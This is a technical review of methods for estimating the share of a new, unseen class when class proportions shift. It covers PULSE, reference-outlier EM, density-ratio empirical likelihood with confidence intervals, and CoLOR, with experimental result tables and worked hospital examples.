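For the rough shares, Garg and colleagues assume that each class has a threshold above which the classifier's scores for that class belong only to its members. With n training examples and m deployment cases, the sum of the absolute errors is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

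√(k³ log(4k/δ)/n) + √(k² log(4k/δ)/m).

In the first term, each class has roughly 1/k of the training examples, which multiplies its error by √k, and adding up k errors multiplies the total by k. The second term grows more slowly because all the classes share the same deployment sample. For δ = 0.1, going from 10 known classes to 85 without weakening the bound would take about 830 times as many training examples and 98 times as many deployment cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors may grow much more slowly.

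The proof covers the shares before step 4. Normalising multiplies the bound by at most 2/(1 − ν), which is 2.5 in the running example. If the groups above the thresholds are not pure, the bound has an extra term, the sum over all known classes of (1 − q_j) R_j/K_j. This is the same upward error as before, and more data will not remove it.

The single PU problem in step 6 has its own sampling error, which does not depend on k. The number of classes affects ν only through the quality of the resampled data and the second classifier. This is the main theoretical reason to expect PULSE to do better than subtraction when there are many classes.

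### Results on seven data sets

Garg and colleagues built test problems from seven labelled data sets. In each, they chose some classes at random and combined them into a single new class. They split the examples of every other class at random between training and deployment, so that the class shares differed between the two, and then removed the deployment labels. The true ν ranged from 0.22 to 0.64. They averaged the results over three random seeds. Unlike in their 2021 experiments, they did not use deployment labels to decide when to stop training.

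The table gives the absolute error in ν. "Separate" means solving k PU problems and subtracting, and "pooled" means treating all the training data as one class.

| Data | Known classes | True ν | PULSE | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 9 | 0.215 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 85 | 0.298 | 0.078 | 0.298 | 0.046 |
| Entity30, photographs | 24 | 0.394 | 0.054 | 0.394 | 0.135 |
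| Newsgroups20, online posts | 16 | 0.373 | 0.061 | 0.373 | 0.176 |
| Tabula Muris, mouse cells | 28 | 0.637 | 0.058 | 0.307 | 0.071 |
| BreakHis, breast tumours | 6 | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| DermNet, skin diseases | 18 | 0.313 | 0.043 | 0.313 | 0.083 |

On four of the seven data sets, the separate method's error equals the true ν, which means it found no new cases. These four have between 16 and 85 known classes. On BreakHis, which has six known tumour types, the method was almost as accurate as PULSE, as one would expect if errors add up over classes. Other factors also matter. Tabula Muris has 28 known cell types, yet the method found roughly half of the new cells, perhaps because the known types are easy to tell apart. The k-way classifier distinguished them with 93% accuracy.

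Garg and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller experiment with photographs of faces, where seven age groups were the known classes and people over 70 were the new one. The separate method had an error of 0.11, the same as an ordinary classifier that never reports a new class, while PULSE had an error of 0.01. The separate method failed with only seven classes, probably because people in neighbouring age groups look so similar.

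The pooled method's error on CIFAR-10 is larger than the true share ν, so at least one run must have overestimated ν. If all three runs did, the average estimate was about 55%, when 22% of the photographs were new. Overestimation fits the argument that pooling counts changes among the known classes as new cases.

On CIFAR-100, however, pooling beat PULSE, with an error of 0.046 against 0.078. Garg and colleagues' summary claim that PULSE outperformed the alternatives on all the data sets is therefore wrong for CIFAR-100. The pooled method used the Elkan–Noto estimator, so two opposite errors may have partly cancelled, but the published figures do not show the direction of the errors.

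Other tests suggest that the result on CIFAR-100 does not reflect a general advantage of pooling. Garg and colleagues changed the number of classes they withheld from three of the data sets:

| Data | True ν | PULSE | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.406 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.232 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.583 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.448 | 0.052 | 0.448 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.568 | 0.088 | 0.568 | 0.187 |
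| Newsgroups20 | 0.645 | 0.044 | 0.645 | 0.085 |
| Newsgroups20 | 0.769 | 0.179 | 0.769 | 0.064 |

PULSE was more accurate than pooling in five of these six tests, including both on CIFAR-100. PULSE did worst when 77% of the newsgroup posts were new, and pooling's error in that test was about a third of PULSE's. The separate method found no new posts even in that test.

Garg and colleagues also compared PULSE with general open-set domain adaptation methods. These methods do not estimate ν directly, so the researchers used the fraction of cases each method labelled as new as its estimate. BODA, the only one with reported results for all seven data sets, had errors between 0.077 and 0.41. It beat PULSE in one of the additional tests, with an error of 0.03 compared with 0.088 on CIFAR-100 when 57% of the photographs were new.

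### Errors in the known shares

An accurate estimate of ν does not guarantee accurate shares for the known classes. On Tabula Muris, PULSE's error in ν was 0.058, but the absolute errors in the known shares added up to 0.388, more than the 0.363 total of the true known shares. A laboratory could have relied on the estimated share of new cells, but not on the breakdown of the rest. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied PULSE to data on mobile phones.

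The separate method had a smaller total error in the known shares on two of the seven data sets. Its total was 0.279 on Tabula Muris and 0.062 on CIFAR-10, where PULSE had 0.091. PULSE was more accurate on the other five. The difference was tiny on BreakHis (0.090 for PULSE and 0.094 for the separate method) but large on CIFAR-100 (0.365 and 6.31).

### Dependence on the classifier and the one-class estimator

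Weaknesses in PULSE's components make its estimates less accurate. In one test, Garg and colleagues replaced Best Bin Estimation with DEDPUL and changed how they trained the second classifier. PULSE's error in ν rose from 0.008 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, from 0.078 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.061 to 0.223 on the newsgroup posts. Because they made both changes at once, the test does not show which mattered more.

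PULSE's error fell from 0.078 to 0.052 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.054 to 0.002 on Entity30 when Garg and colleagues started from networks already trained on unlabelled photographs. The Entity30 network had trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which Entity30 comes, so its training data probably included unlabelled photographs of the "new" objects. A monitoring team could get a similar benefit by training on its own unlabelled deployment data, but a network trained on nothing like the new class may do worse. With the same pretrained network, the separate method still had an error of 0.32 on Entity30, so better image features did not stop its errors from adding up.

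### Limits of the method and the tests

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the total is a heuristic, and hope to replace it with a method that estimates all the shares together. They also warn that PULSE can fail unless the highest scores belong almost entirely to one class. Liu and colleagues add that PULSE provides no confidence intervals. An analyst cannot calculate them from the bounds above either, because those bounds contain unspecified constants.

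Like the 2021 experiments, these tests provide little evidence about small new classes. In the seven main data sets, the new class made up more than a fifth of the deployment data, and PULSE's median error was 0.054. Only the test on faces had a much smaller new class, about 11%. Garg and colleagues do not report a test with ν = 0, which would show how often PULSE finds a new class when there is none.

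The experiments divide each known class at random between training and deployment, so its members look the same in both. The results therefore measure how well PULSE works when the label-shift assumption holds. Garg and colleagues leave to future work the case where known classes change in appearance. Their released code can also generate new test problems from the same data sets with a different number of known classes.

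## Using reference outliers or a density model instead

Garg and colleagues' PULSE method, like the one-class estimators, relies on inputs that the new class almost never produces. Two methods from 2025 instead make an assumption about the new class's distribution. One uses a set of outliers as a stand-in for the new class, and the other restricts the mathematical form of that class's distribution. Both allow the new class to overlap with the known ones.

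### Treating reference outliers as the new class

*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) adds a detector and a set of reference outliers to the existing classifier, which needs no retraining. The detector gives each input x a score h(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that x belongs to a known class. The reference outliers are inputs that belong to none of the known classes. For example, a hospital might use old records of patients with other diseases.

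Whether 0.8 is the right probability for a patient depends on how common outliers are, so the method begins by working out which mix of known cases and outliers the scores are right for. Let ρ be the share of known cases in that mix, μ₁ the detector's average score on known training data, and μ₀ its average score on the reference outliers. If the scores are correct probabilities, their average over the mix equals ρ:

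ρ = ρμ₁ + (1 − ρ)μ₀, which gives ρ = μ₀/(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

If the detector's scores average 0.10 on outliers and 0.95 on known data, ρ is 0.10/(0.10 + 1 − 0.95), or about 0.667. The scores are then correct for a population with two known cases for every outlier, which is probably the mix used to calibrate the detector. ρ is a property of the detector, so it can't be used as an estimate of ν.

The estimate of ρ can be sensitive to small errors. If both averages were 0.01 higher, ρ would be 0.733.

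*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that, when nothing has shifted, EM leaves the training shares unchanged only if they equal the classifier's average predicted probabilities. If they differ, EM estimates a shift even though none occurred.

The next stage runs EM over k+1 classes. The classifier's probabilities g_j(x), the training shares t_j and the current estimates r_j have the same meaning as in the closed-set version. The detector's score splits each case between the known classes and the new one:

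G_j(x) = h(x) g_j(x) for the known classes, and G_{k+1}(x) = 1 − h(x).

The matching reference shares are s_j = ρt_j for the known classes and s_{k+1} = 1 − ρ for the outliers. Each round then makes two updates, where m is the number of deployment cases:

w_j(x) = (r_j/s_j) G_j(x) / [(r_1/s_1) G_1(x) + … + (r_{k+1}/s_{k+1}) G_{k+1}(x)]

new r_j = the sum of w_j(x) over all deployment cases, divided by m.

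The final value of r_{k+1} is the estimate of ν.

Suppose ρ is 2/3 and the training data are half A and half B, so A, B and the outliers each have a reference share of one third. The current estimate is 50% A, 30% B and 20% new. The detector gives a patient a 40% probability of having a known disease, and the classifier splits that 30 to 70 between A and B. The combined probabilities are 12% for A, 28% for B and 60% for new. After the adjustment they become 23%, 32% and 45%, so the patient counts as 0.45 of a new case.

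Ye and colleagues assume that new-class cases in deployment have the same distribution as the reference outliers. The method then doesn't have to learn what the new class looks like, and the problem becomes ordinary label shift with k+1 classes. They prove that the negative log-likelihood is therefore convex in the k+1 shares, so EM cannot get stuck at a local optimum. If the real new class looks different from the outliers, the method has no examples of it, and its estimates can go wrong in the same ways as closed-set estimates.

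EM also needs calibrated probabilities. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), only complete calibration ensures that EM converges to the true shares. The detector's probabilities must therefore be calibrated too, and an analyst can calibrate them only against the reference outliers.

### Correcting the detector's mistakes

The last stage allows for a detector whose scores are not correct probabilities. Suppose the detector outputs only 0 or 1, and labels 95% of known cases and 10% of outliers as known. If 20% of deployment cases are new and resemble the outliers, it labels

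0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%

of them as known. Ye and colleagues show that, with such a detector and unchanged proportions among the known classes, EM simply returns this fraction. The estimate of ν would be 22%.

Their correction is based on the formula

known share = (average deployment score − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀),

which here gives 0.68/0.85, or exactly 80%. It is the two-class confusion-matrix correction again, with "known" and "outlier" as the classes. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the smallest of the three samples, but it grows when μ₁ and μ₀ are close together, because the detector then barely separates the two groups.

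The formula works only if every known class has the same average score or the known classes' relative proportions have stayed the same. Suppose A patients average 0.99 and B patients 0.91, so the average over equal numbers is 0.95. If every deployment patient had B and there were no new disease, the formula would still give ν as 4.7%. An analyst could reduce this error by weighting each class's average score by its estimated share of the known cases.

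### The cost of unrepresentative outliers

Average scores are enough to illustrate what happens when the reference outliers are a poor match. This is a simplified calculation, not the full method of Ye and colleagues, which also runs EM on the individual scores. Suppose the reference outliers average 0.10, but patients with the new disease average 0.40 because they look more like patients with known diseases. If 20% of patients have the new disease, the average deployment score is

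0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

The formula then gives a known share of 0.74/0.85, or 87%, and puts ν at about 0.13 instead of 0.20. With the all-or-nothing detector, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.16, so the correction would have moved the estimate further from 0.20.

The estimate can also be too high. If the new patients averaged 0.02, they would be easier to spot than the reference outliers, and the estimate would be about 0.22. So this estimate is not a lower bound on ν, even with unlimited data, unlike one based on the largest admissible known share.

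The formula's estimate is the true ν times (μ₁ − the new cases' average score)/(μ₁ − μ₀), a factor of 0.65 in the first example. If the new cases keep the same average score, this factor stays constant, so the estimate doubles when ν does. A hospital could therefore track an outbreak's growth without knowing its exact size. If the hospital later confirms some cases in the laboratory, it can use them as the reference set, although the first patients tested may be sicker than most.

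### Tests on images

Ye and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of object. They trained three networks on each and combined them with five existing outlier detectors. New images came from other collections, which they grouped as "near" or "far" by how closely they resembled the known images. There were 1, 10 or 100 known images for every new one, so ν was 50%, 9% or 1%. The smaller values are closer than those in the PULSE experiments to what a monitoring team would usually face.

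The researchers made synthetic reference outliers by blending training images with random noise, in a ratio of 80 to 20 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and 90 to 10 for CIFAR-100. For the two CIFAR datasets, they then fitted a logistic regression to convert each detector's output into a score between 0 and 1. For ImageNet-200, they used a simple threshold.

The table shows results for near images when the most common known class was 100 times as common as the rarest. The error measure is the average squared error in the ratio of each known class's share of the known deployment cases to its share of the training data. It therefore measures error in the proportions among the known classes, not in ν. Among the detectors, OpenMax models the typical features of each known class, while MLS uses the classifier's largest raw output.

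| Data | ν | Assuming no shift | Closed-set EM | With OpenMax | With MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 1.540 | 0.388 | 0.165 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 1.540 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.540 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 1.405 | 1.100 | 0.511 | 0.415 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9% | 1.405 | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.405 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.120 |
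| ImageNet-200 | 50% | 1.405 | 1.272 | 0.820 | 0.217 |
| ImageNet-200 | 9% | 1.405 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1% | 1.405 | 0.116 | 0.019 | 0.081 |

The method greatly reduced the error when half the images were new, but when only 1% were new, using a detector could add more error than ignoring the new class. At 1%, MLS was worse than closed-set EM on both CIFAR collections, and another detector, Ash, had an error of 0.366 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.002 for closed-set EM. MLS did better than OpenMax when ν was 50%, and OpenMax did better at the two lower values, so the best detector depends on ν, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

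Far images were sometimes harder. On CIFAR-100 with ν at 50%, the error was 2.341 with OpenMax and 1.366 with MLS, compared with 1.405 when assuming no shift. Closed-set EM had an error of 9.862, probably because the classifier put most of these images into a few known classes. On ImageNet-200, far images raised the error with OpenMax from 0.820 to 2.739 but lowered it with MLS from 0.217 to 0.126.

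Ye and colleagues plot their estimates of ν, the share of known images, against the true values. The points lie roughly along straight lines, and the correction brings them closer to the true values. The formula predicts a straight line even when the reference outliers are unrepresentative, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. They also varied the proportion of noise in the outliers from 10% to 50%. With OpenMax on CIFAR-100, the error for near images at ν = 50% stayed between 0.51 and 0.61. This suggests that the amount of noise matters little, but all these outliers were noisy training images, so the test does not cover other kinds of reference set.

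### Restricting the form of the new class

Liu and colleagues need no outliers. They assume a density-ratio model, in which the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' densities is a linear function of chosen features. Taking class 1 as the baseline,

f_j(x) = f_1(x) × exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x))

for every other known class and for the new class. Here φ(x) is a list of features that the analyst picks in advance, β_j · φ(x) is their weighted sum, and α_j is a constant. The features can be the raw measurements, their squares and products, or the internal features of a trained neural network. The baseline f_1 can have any shape, which is why statisticians call the model semiparametric.

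This assumption is familiar for the known classes. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) uses the same model for training data with wrong labels and derives it from the class probabilities of a multinomial logistic regression. If such a regression fits the training data well, that is evidence that the model holds for the known classes. Using the model here also requires assuming that the new class follows the same pattern.

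That step is what makes ν identifiable. Consider again a test score with mean 0 in the known class and mean 3 in the new one, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The log density ratio is 3x − 4.5, a straight line. Now let the known class make up 80% of cases, and relabel a random tenth of it as new. The deployment data stay the same, but the density ratio for the enlarged new class becomes

[0.08 + 0.20 × exp(3x − 4.5)] / 0.28.

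At scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, the logarithm of this ratio is −1.2, 0 and 4.2, whereas the original values were −4.5, 0 and 4.5. The new values do not lie on a line, so the model rules out the relabelling.

The model can identify ν even when irreducibility fails. For example, irreducibility fails if the new class has a standard deviation of 2, and an ideal anchor-region method would then estimate a true ν of 20% as 17.8%. The log density ratio in this case is a quadratic function of the score, so an analyst who includes both the score and its square in φ(x) can still recover the 20%.

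The restriction can determine ν only if it rules out some possible new classes, though. If the only data are predicted labels with two possible values, as in the running example, the log ratio has two values, and a straight line passes through any two points. Every possible new class then fits the model, so ν remains undetermined. Adding features makes the assumption easier to satisfy but leaves more coefficients to estimate.

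### Fitting the model

Liu and colleagues estimate everything together by maximum empirical likelihood. Instead of choosing a formula for f_1, they give each observed case, from training or deployment, a weight that represents its probability under f_1. The weights must add up to one, and they must still do so after multiplication by exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x)) for each of the other classes. The EM algorithm then works as follows:

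1. Choose starting values for the class shares and coefficients.
2. For each deployment case, multiply each class's current share by exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x)), with both coefficients set to zero for class 1. Divide the results by their total to get the probability of each class.
3. Average these probabilities over the deployment cases to get the new shares.
4. Fit a multinomial logistic regression with k+1 classes to the pooled data. A training case counts fully towards its own class, while a deployment case counts towards every class in proportion to its probabilities.
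5. Adjust the regression's constants for the sizes of the classes in the pool, and repeat from step 2 until the log-likelihood hardly rises.

Unlike closed-set EM, this algorithm refits a classifier in every round. Since there are no labelled new cases, the new class's coefficients come entirely from the fractional deployment cases. Standard regression software can carry out step 4. A round never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so Liu and colleagues recommend trying several starting values.

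### Confidence intervals for the new-class share

The likelihood also gives a confidence interval for ν. To test a candidate value of ν, the analyst fixes it, refits the other quantities, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. Twice this drop is the likelihood-ratio statistic. If the candidate is the true value, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. The 95% interval therefore contains every value of ν for which the statistic is at most 3.84. The same procedure works for each known class's share.

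Liu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, these are the first statistically valid confidence intervals for class shares in this setting. Blanchard and colleagues' earlier limits were one-sided and covered only one known class. No informative upper limit on ν holds for every distribution, so the new intervals have an upper end only because the density-ratio model excludes most distributions. Their width does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

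### The comparison with PULSE

Liu and colleagues first compared their method with PULSE on simulated data. Three known classes and one new class each had a normal distribution over six features, with different means but the same spread. Each data set contained 1,200 training cases and 1,200 deployment cases. In the deployment data, 40% of cases belonged to the new class and 20% to each known class. The new class overlapped so heavily with the others that even the best dividing line between it and its nearest neighbours would put about 19% of cases on the wrong side.

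The table gives averages over 1,000 data sets in which the first known class made up half the training data. Relative bias is the average error as a percentage of the true share. Typical error is the root mean square error, in percentage points.

| Class | True share | PULSE, relative bias | PULSE, typical error | Liu and colleagues, relative bias | Liu and colleagues, typical error | Intervals containing the true share |
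|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second known class | 20% | 12.5% | 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.9 | 94.0% |
| Third known class | 20% | −4.0% | 5.5 | −1.0% | 3.3 | 93.8% |
| New class | 40% | 5.0% | 10.5 | 0.75% | 4.0 | 95.1% |

Results were similar when the three known classes were equally common in training. Across both versions, the density-ratio method's relative bias was at most 1%, and its 95% intervals contained the true share 93.3% to 95.1% of the time.

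The main problem with PULSE's estimates of ν was their variability. The average was about 42%, only two points too high, but individual estimates were typically off by more than ten points. The density-ratio method had a typical error of four points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly eight points either side of the estimate, even though its model was exactly right.

The simulation drew the classes from normal distributions with the same spread, so the estimator's assumption of linear log density ratios held by construction. Normal distributions also have positive density everywhere, so no class had the anchor region that PULSE assumes. The simulation therefore shows that the estimator and its intervals work when their assumption holds, and that PULSE loses accuracy when its own does not, but it cannot show which assumption is more realistic.

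The other comparison used real data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price bands, with 20 features such as memory size and weight. Liu and colleagues treated the most expensive band as new. They trained on 250 phones from each of the other three bands and used the remaining 1,250 phones as deployment data.

| Price band | True share | Density-ratio estimate | 95% interval | PULSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
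| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5–23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6–21.0% | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0–21.4% | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7–44.2% | 38.8% |

The two methods were about equally accurate for the new band, with PULSE slightly closer. They differed in the known bands, where PULSE's absolute errors added up to 32 percentage points and the density-ratio method's to less than three. A retailer who wanted only the share of new phones would have had no reason to prefer either method, but PULSE's estimates would have badly misled one deciding how many phones of each known type to stock.

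The phone data is better evidence than the simulation, because nobody constructed it to fit the model. Still, it is only one data set with one new class, and it is a favourable case. The price bands are ordered and the new band is at the end, so a weighted sum of features that separates cheap phones from mid-priced ones may well separate mid-priced phones from expensive ones too. Liu and colleagues do not report what happens when a middle band is new. They also leave penalised versions of the method for large numbers of features to future work, so these results provide little evidence about photographs, which most tests of PULSE have used.

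### When the model is wrong

Training data cannot show whether the new class has the assumed form. In the test-score example, an analyst who has measured the known class perfectly still cannot tell whether the new class has a standard deviation of 1 or 2. Suppose it is 2, but the analyst leaves the squared score out of φ(x). With unlimited data and the known class's distribution known exactly, maximum likelihood then estimates ν at about 12.5%, when the true value is 20%. The anchor-region estimate of 17.8% is closer, although its assumption fails too.

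A mistake like this may show up in the deployment data: the fitted model would predict far fewer very high scores than the data contain, and adding the squared score would improve the fit. But analysts can find only the kinds of departure they think to look for. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the linear form with a neural network for the ratios between known classes, which have labelled examples to learn from, but the new class would still need its own assumption.

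The theory behind the intervals requires ν to be above zero, which further limits their use for monitoring. When there is no new class, its coefficients do not affect the distribution of the data, so the data cannot determine them, and maximising the likelihood fits them to chance patterns. The likelihood-ratio statistic then no longer has the chi-squared distribution that the 3.84 cut-off relies on. An interval from 3% to 9% would therefore not establish, at the usual 5% error rate, that a new class exists. The theory also does not cover known classes that have disappeared from the deployment data. In both the simulation and the phone data, 40% of cases were new, so these results do not show how well the intervals work when a new class has only just begun to appear.

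## When the known classes change in appearance too

Every method so far has relied on the known classes looking the same in deployment as in training. Suppose a hospital's training scans all show one known disease, and 90% of them came from an old scanner and 10% from a new one. The hospital then buys more of the new scanners, which now produce 40% of its scans of the disease. The table shows what happens without a new disease, and with one that makes up 20% of cases and looks like nothing in the training data:

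| Scan | Training data | Deployment, ν = 0 | Deployment, ν = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known disease, old scanner | 90% | 60% | 48% |
| Known disease, new scanner | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| New disease | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When nobody has the new disease, the smallest ratio of deployment to training is 60/90, so a PU estimator puts the known disease at 66.7% and ν at 33.3% instead of 0. When the new disease makes up 20% of the deployment data, the smallest ratio is 48/90 and the estimate of ν is 46.7%. Irreducibility holds because the new disease never resembles the known one, but the estimate is still wrong.

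Pooling known classes whose proportions had changed caused the same kind of error. Here the error arises within a single class, and a larger sample would not remove it. A positive estimate of ν is therefore no longer evidence that a new class is present, and the estimate is no longer a lower bound on ν. The same would happen if a mild form of the disease rose from 10% to 40% of cases.

A hospital that had recorded which scanner took each training scan could treat the disease on each scanner as a separate known class. That would restore label shift, and the estimate of ν in the second column would be zero. But Wald and Saria point out in *Birds of an Odd Feather* (2023) that this requires someone to define and label every subgroup whose frequency might change. PULSE has the same limitation, because it corrects the proportions of the labelled classes but not the mix within each one. Zhou, Guo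 and colleagues note in *ODS* (2023) that black-box shift estimation, a closed-set method, also approximates the class shares poorly once the inputs within each class have changed.

### Background shift and an impossibility result

Chaudhari and colleagues use the term "background shift" for any difference between the known cases in training and those in deployment. The class shares may change, the members of a class may look different, or both. If b(x) is the distribution of all known cases in deployment, then

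p_deploy(x) = (1 − ν) b(x) + ν f_new(x).

Under label shift, b is a mixture of f_1 … f_k, which the analyst can estimate from labelled examples. Under background shift, b is also unknown, and unless it is restricted in some way, any part of the deployment data could belong to the known classes.

Strong positivity, which is enough to recover every share under label shift, does not supply that restriction. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this with four possible inputs. Here is their construction, with the one free quantity set to 2%:

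| Symptom pattern | A in training | B in training | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 50% |

Two hypothetical hospitals have these data. In the first, all patients with known diseases show pattern 3 and all patients with the new disease show pattern 4. In the second, these two patterns are swapped. The new disease never produces patterns 1 and 2 in either hospital, so they are anchor regions for A and B, and strong positivity holds.

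Any algorithm receives the same data from both hospitals, so if it confuses known and new patients 30% of the time in one, it does so 70% of the time in the other. Its expected error is therefore 50% or more in at least one hospital, no better than tossing a coin, even though a perfect rule exists for each. The share of new patients is just as uncertain as the labels, because the same data could come from a third hospital with no new disease, where patterns 3 and 4 have become more common among patients with A and B.

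Wald and Saria had already used the same exchange of roles to prove that detection is impossible without assumptions about the distributions. The later result is stronger because it holds even with anchor regions. Both are worst-case results, so detection may still be possible after some changes of scanner.

### Separability from the training data

Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with two requirements:

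- the new class is separable from the known ones, so that some rule tells them apart without error;
- known cases in deployment stay within the range of inputs that the known classes produced in training.

The new class must not overlap with the training data. In each of the two hospitals above, the new patients are completely distinct from the known patients in deployment, but they show a pattern that a few training patients also had, so they fail this requirement. The known classes may still overlap with each other, and their frequencies may change in any way within the range that training covers.

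If both requirements hold, ν is the fraction of deployment cases that fall outside the training range. In the scanner example, that fraction is 20%, however many scans come from each scanner. Wald and Saria prove that ν is identifiable under this condition.

As before, new patients who look like training patients make the estimate too low. Violating the second requirement makes it too high. If a third scanner model, absent from training, had produced 5% of the known patients' scans, the estimate would be 24%, which is four points too high. The hospital cannot tell from deployment data that the extra points come from a scanner rather than a disease, unless someone records the scanner or examines the patients.

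With finite samples, inputs that are rare in training cause almost as much trouble as inputs that are absent. Wald and Saria therefore make a more flexible assumption, which they call the scarcity of unicorns. For every group of inputs that a model could flag and that makes up at most a small fraction β of the training data, the assumption limits how much more common the group can be among the known cases in deployment. If known and new cases are perfectly separable, this is needed only for β = 0, but a larger β allows for sampling error and a little overlap between them.

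### How CoLOR finds the new class

The main idea of Chaudhari and colleagues' method, CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), is to flag as much of the deployment data as possible while keeping false alarms on the training data below a limit. The idea comes from CoNoC, Wald and Saria's method.

A short formula explains why this should work. Let F be the fraction of deployment cases that a detector flags as new, and let a be the fraction of known deployment cases that it flags by mistake. Wald and Saria show that the fraction of deployment cases it gets wrong is

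ν − F + 2(1 − ν)a.

Since ν is fixed, a good detector has a large F and a small a. The analyst can measure F but not a, because the known deployment cases have no labels, so the analyst uses the false-alarm rate on training data instead. The scarcity assumption limits how far that rate can be from a.

In the scanner example, a detector that flags only the new disease has F = 20%, a = 0 and no errors. If it also flagged the new scanner's images, F would rise to 52%, but it would then flag 10% of the training data, which is more than a 1% limit allows.

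CoLOR applies the rule as follows:

1. Split the training data and the deployment data, holding out part of each.
2. Build a network that computes one set of features for each input and feeds them to two kinds of output. One output for each known class handles ordinary classification, and several "novelty heads" give scores for being new.
3. Assign each novelty head a target for the fraction of deployment data to flag. Chaudhari and colleagues use ten targets, from 2% to 45%.
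4. Train all the outputs together. Each novelty head tries to avoid flagging training examples, under a penalty that pushes it towards its target on the deployment data.
5. On the held-out data, reject every head that flags more than a fraction β of the training examples. Chaudhari and colleagues set β to 1%.
6. From the remaining heads, choose the one that flags the most deployment cases.

Step 4 reverses the rule, minimising false alarms for a given amount of flagging. Wald and Saria found that optimising the original rule directly gave poor results. They suggest that a model trained to flag as many deployment cases as possible learns from many wrong labels, since most of those cases are known, whereas "not new" is correct for every training example. Steps 5 and 6 restore the original rule. CoNoC trained a separate model for each target, which is slow for large networks, and it did not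 classify the known cases.

The limit β can be set too high or too low. If only 0.5% of the training scans had come from the new scanner, a limit of 1% would let the method flag all of that scanner's images along with the new disease. It would then mark 52% of deployment cases as new when the true share is 20%. A lower limit would prevent this, but with few training examples, a few chance false alarms might rule out a good detector. Wald and Saria suggest checking how common rare groups become at a second hospital where nobody suspects a new disease. This helps only if the shift there is at least as large as the one in deployment.

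### Why a rare new class gets lost

The PU methods described earlier usually start with a classifier that separates training data from deployment data. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, such a classifier would still work here. It would give the new cases a probability of 1 of coming from deployment, and every known case a lower probability. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this, so the advantage they claim for CoLOR applies to limited data and imperfect models.

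Suppose a simple model can flag either the new disease or the new scanner's images, but not both. When ν is 20%, the new scanner accounts for 32% of deployment data and 10% of training data, a difference of 22 percentage points. The difference for the new disease is 20 points, so a model trained to distinguish deployment data from training data does slightly better by flagging the scanner. When ν is 5%, the differences are 28 points for the scanner and 5 for the disease, so the disease has little influence on training. When ν is 40%, the differences are 14 points for the scanner and 40 for the disease, and the model flags the disease even without CoLOR's limit on false alarms. That limit rules out flagging the scanner in all three cases.

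Chaudhari and colleagues prove a result in the same direction for linear models with more features than training cases. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random new case gets a higher score than a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5. Under their conditions, the constrained rule has an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while the ordinary classifier's is below 0.5. Together, these conditions require the new class to make up no more than one deployment case in 65,536. The theorem proves that the gap can be large, but it does not explain results for a new class of 7%.

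### Experiments with shifted known classes

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database and on the mouse cells of Tabula Muris. They withheld one diagnosis or cell type from training as the new class, then randomly varied the proportions of the others between training and deployment. The learner had no subgroup labels, and the new class always made up less than a tenth of the deployment data. CoNoC had a higher AUROC than both a classifier separating training from deployment data and a method that reweights the training data in 12 of 15 runs on the patient records and 6 of 8 on the cells. When the known classes did not shift, CoNoC had no advantage.

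Chaudhari and colleagues used larger networks and three data sets. In each run they treated one class as new and changed the hidden make-up of the known classes:

- **SUN397**, photographs of places. The known classes were kinds of indoor scene, such as shops and workplaces, and the proportions of subtypes such as bakeries changed. The new class was a kind of natural landscape, averaging 7% of the deployment data.
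- **CIFAR-100**. The known classes were aquatic mammals, flowers, fish and birds, whose subtypes changed in proportion. The new class, such as rockets or butterflies, averaged 7%.
- **Amazon Reviews**, in which the classes are product categories. The balance of positive and negative reviews changed, and the new category averaged 16%, ranging from 7% to 32%.

The table gives averages for three measures. AUPRC summarises what share of the flagged cases are really new as the detector flags more cases. Guessing gives an AUPRC of about ν, so AUPRC is the more informative measure for a rare class. OSCR also accounts for whether the method classifies known cases correctly. The "classifier" column is for a model that separates training from deployment data, and the last column gives the best result among the other methods trained on the same data.

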